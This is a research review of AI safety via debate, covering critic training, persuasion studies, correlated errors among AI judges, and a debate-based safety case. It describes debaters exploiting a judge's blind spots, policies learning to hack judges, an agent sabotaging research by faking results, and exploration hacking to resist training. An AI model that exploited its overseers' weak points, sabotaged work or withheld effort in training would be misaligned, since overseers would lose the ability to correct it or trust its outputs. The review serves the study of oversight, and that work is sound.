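In self-play, the critic improves along with the proposer and should keep finding new weaknesses. If a fixed critic worked just as well, developers could avoid training a model to win arguments against correct solutions.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected the ones a weaker judge scored highest, instead of training the models. Like training, this favours answers the judge scores highly. They used 28 questions involving programming, logic puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic.

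On the programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, but it increased accuracy when the judge also read a critique of each solution. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. The benefit again seemed to come from having an objection at all, rather than from pushing the critic harder to win. Giving the proposer more time to think did not produce the same improvement on programming questions and puzzles, though on formal proofs it worked better than adding a critic.

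Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments with a separate critic that did not change during training, accuracy was no better than in the baseline, and they infer that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. When they instead showed the judge two solutions side by side with no critique, the policy learned to hack the judge even faster than in the baseline, so a second solution was evidently no substitute for a critique.

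The two groups' results are compatible if a fixed critic works only for a while. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run, in which a proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suggest that a better critic may help only under greater pressure. Their estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

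A critic can learn to recognize a wrong answer and still fail to give the judge a convincing reason to reject it. Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train one critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or too inconsistently, for the critic to learn from its responses. Saunders and colleagues had found a related problem in 2022. As models grew, their critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

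## Whether the conditions of good human argument hold in AI debate

People in the experiments argued best when they believed what they were arguing, wanted the right answer more than they wanted to win, were about equally able, and made different mistakes, and when someone could check the step that settled the question. The less AI debate meets these conditions, the weaker the experiments are as evidence for it. But AI debate also has its own theory, which assumes that debaters argue to win. If debaters don't believe what they argue, or care more about winning than about the right answer, that weakens only the analogy with people. Unequal ability, shared mistakes and a judge who can't check the decisive step are problems for the theory as well.

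### Assigned and chosen sides

In group decisions, sincere dissenters generally did more good than devil's advocates. Most AI debaters resemble devil's advocates, because researchers tell them which answer to defend, and the debaters may be reluctant to defend a false one. Carro and colleagues made each debater argue from a fixed general position, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up expressing the same view in different words. In an earlier study of debates on subjective questions, Carro and several of the same researchers found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs (*AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025).

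If this also holds for factual questions, the models' earlier training gives the true side an advantage in experiments that doesn't come from debate. Training debaters to win with whichever side they are assigned could remove that advantage.

The alternative is to let debaters choose which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tried this and found that wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debate than in consultancy. But a debater may choose a side it doesn't believe, and if both debaters choose the answer they expect the judge to accept, she may hear no opposition.

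A defender of debate can reply that sincerity matters less for AI systems, because a reward for winning can motivate a debater to press its case just as sincere belief motivates a human dissenter. A dissenter's sincere belief is also some evidence that she is right, but a judge is supposed to check the arguments instead of relying on what the debaters believe. This is a good defence of the theory. Human judges may still discount arguments that someone was told to make, but discounting both sides equally gives them no reason to favour the false one.

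### Arguing to win

AI debaters disagree, but they lack the shared incentives that Mercier considers necessary for good discussion. Jiang and colleagues see a fundamental tension in training debaters to persuade the judge, because the most persuasive argument may not be the soundest. They propose resolving disagreements collaboratively instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Slanted rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side had accused the real culprit.

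The usual reply to the objection that debaters don't share the aim of finding the truth is that they don't need to, as long as telling the truth is the best way to win. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so it has more reason to look for them than a colleague who wants to avoid conflict. But this works only if the judge rewards true answers more often than false ones, a condition that the threshold hypothesis also concerns. The lack of a shared aim therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it means that only the judge can keep false answers from winning.

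Debate also lacks one benefit of cooperation. Some groups solved the Wason selection task even though none of their members had the answer at the start, apparently by correcting one another's mistakes. A debater that loses if it changes its answer cannot revise its answer in this way, so a debate between two wrong answers ends with a wrong answer. This matters less in training, where a debater that starts with the right answer should eventually learn to beat opponents defending either wrong answer.

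### Able debaters and less able judges

In most of the human experiments, students argued with other students. When one model argues both sides of a debate, the debaters are also equally able, as the theory requires, but the judge may be much less able than they are.

AI debaters may already be very good at persuading such a judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader tried to get someone to agree with a position on British policy. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters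 did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

Persuasiveness depended more on how many claims a persuader made than on whether they were true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also had almost no sense of when a persuader was making things up, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their impression that the persuader had lied.

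This suggests that persuasive skill helps true and false positions about equally, at least when only one side speaks. But policy questions don't have right answers, and the figures are correlations, since nobody randomly varied how accurate the claims were.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability that do have right answers, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people got no feedback on who was right, an assistant that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had been consistently right. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their answer. However, the questions were unusually misleading. Students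 in a preliminary test got just 47% of them right, when guessing between the two options would have got about 50%.

Both studies are closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody answered the persuader. A debater's opponent can make just as many claims and point out which of the debater's are false. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, greater persuasive skill helped the right answer more than the wrong one. When human judges in those experiments chose wrong answers after debates, the main reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by picking the wrong quotations. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. But software had checked the quotations, so these judges could trust them, and judges of most other questions would not have that help.

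Making a large number of claims is a problem even when both sides can do it. Judges who misread the debate or overlooked key evidence contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, and more text would probably make these mistakes more common. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to limit how much debaters can write, or to make them argue about one claim at a time, as Irving and colleagues proposed.

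### Copies that share their mistakes

Using one model for both sides makes the debaters equal, but if the model has learned a false claim, the copy that should refute it has probably learned it too. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that debaters play almost perfectly. Training rewards a debater for finding flaws, so the debater may learn to detect errors it would once have missed. But training debaters this way can't supply a fact that neither copy has learned or can work out.

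Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from AI judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, then under a standard statistical model the majority will be right 80.5% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

Correlations this high are realistic. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models choose the better of two responses and took repeated votes from each model. On a test designed to mislead judges, the correlation between errors across a model's repeated votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would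 have if their errors had been independent.

Other studies have found much the same. Laddha and colleagues formed ten juries of three small models to mark solutions as right or wrong. The best jury was right barely more often than the best single judge (89.61% against 89.55%), because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge, a decision model called Jev. On 83 questions that Jev had confidently got wrong, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times.

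These figures may exaggerate how often judges are wrong together. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) compared AI judges with people who had voted for one of two chatbot responses. Three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of cases, compared with 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But only one person voted on each comparison. If that person had unusual taste, every sensible judge would disagree with the vote, and Han and Kim could not distinguish this from a shared bias. Wrong answer keys could inflate the other studies' correlations in the same way.

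Some biases matter less in a debate than elsewhere. Three of Han and Kim's five judges favoured responses from their own provider's models, but this would not help either side if both debaters were copies of one model. A preference for a particular role could do more damage. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury awarded 71.7% of 60 debates to the side opposing the motion, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. There were no right answers to check the verdicts against, so the opposing side may have argued better. Developers can test for this kind of bias by switching the debaters' roles, but switching roles would not reveal a false belief that every judge holds.

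### The decisive step and the judge's blind spots

One student with a proof could convince a whole group because the others could follow it. In AI debate, the judge has to check only the last step of an argument, but the theory depends on her getting that step right.

The judge also needs to have something to learn from the debate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier tests with weak judges says that debates without a hidden text sometimes lowered accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model as them. Debate may therefore work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate.

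Carro and colleagues think their results may fit this pattern. Debate lowered the accuracy of three small open models, and perhaps that of Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too similar to the debaters. But debate helped people, who were presumably further below the debaters in ability than Claude was. A judge's general ability may be a poor guide to whether it can check a particular step.

Even a judge who is nearly always right can be a weak safeguard. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that debaters can steer an argument towards points the judge gets wrong. Suppose an honest debater defends a true claim by splitting it into two parts each round, and a dishonest opponent chooses which part to split next. After ten rounds, the debate could have ended at any of 1,024 final steps. If the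 judge is wrong about 1% of them, she would reject the true claim at about ten, and the opponent needs to find only one. The honest debater could avoid that step by splitting the claim differently, but only if it foresaw her mistake.

Systematic mistakes in human judgments do much more harm than random ones, because they are predictable and debaters can learn to exploit them. Debaters can't predict random mistakes, which also tend to cancel out over many training debates. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers how to design a debate that still works when a small, unknown share of human judgments is wrong.

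Voudouris proposes a jury of people as a partial remedy. A step that fools one juror is less likely to fool the majority if jurors have different blind spots, but voting can make the error more likely to prevail if they share the same ones. Carro and colleagues discuss a related paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that diverse juries could help and call for other solutions. Carro and colleagues' results with AI panels are consistent with the warning about shared errors, since majority votes preserved false beliefs that most judges on a panel shared. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

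Those panels were only a partial test of the remedy, because the debaters defended fixed statements and could not search for the ones most likely to fool a jury. The experiment shows how well juries do on typical debates, but not how well they would do against a debater looking for the jury's weak points.

Better training might help judges too. In a study by Jones and colleagues, people who were told after each conversation whether their answer was right followed consistently right assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. But they may have learned only whom to trust, which helps little when both debaters are copies of the same model. Judges would need practice finding flaws in arguments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgment and lack of expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and say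 that researchers have studied the psychology of these judgments far too little.

### From accurate verdicts to a safe system

Even if the judge's verdicts are accurate, the AI system trained on them might still be unsafe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

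The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What could make it false | What the safety case relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | The agent holds back its best strategies during training | Evidence that it has explored the strategies that earn high rewards |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers in most cases | Flaws that neither debater can find, or systematic errors by judges | A debate method that defeats such arguments, and reliable human judgments |
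| The agent stays honest in use | Unfamiliar tasks, or an agent that behaved well only in training | Debates about its work, and further training, for as long as it is in use |
| Its remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Several errors that together amount to sabotage | A setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions |

The first claim is a major gap. A model might resist training by avoiding a winning argument, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule it out, though they suggested several approaches, such as examining the model's internal workings. The students in the experiments had no comparable reason to hide a good argument.

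Most debate experiments address the second claim, but they test only part of it. Elasky and colleagues say they tested whether debate makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate on problems with checkable answers, a narrower requirement than the full safety case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published prover-estimator debate, the method the safety case depended on, but it can establish only answers that have stable arguments.

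The fourth claim matters because debate training can only make errors rare. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues treat these as if the agent had chosen them to do as much damage as possible, so the setting is safe enough only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten. To make sabotage harder, the company would also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. This argument fails in a setting where one bad action could cause a catastrophe, and so does the plan to correct the agent by further training.

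People also want more than correct answers from such an agent. A research paper can mislead its readers without containing a false statement, but Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They leave open how far honesty in answering questions would extend to an agent's actions, and they judge their overall argument "not strong with current techniques".
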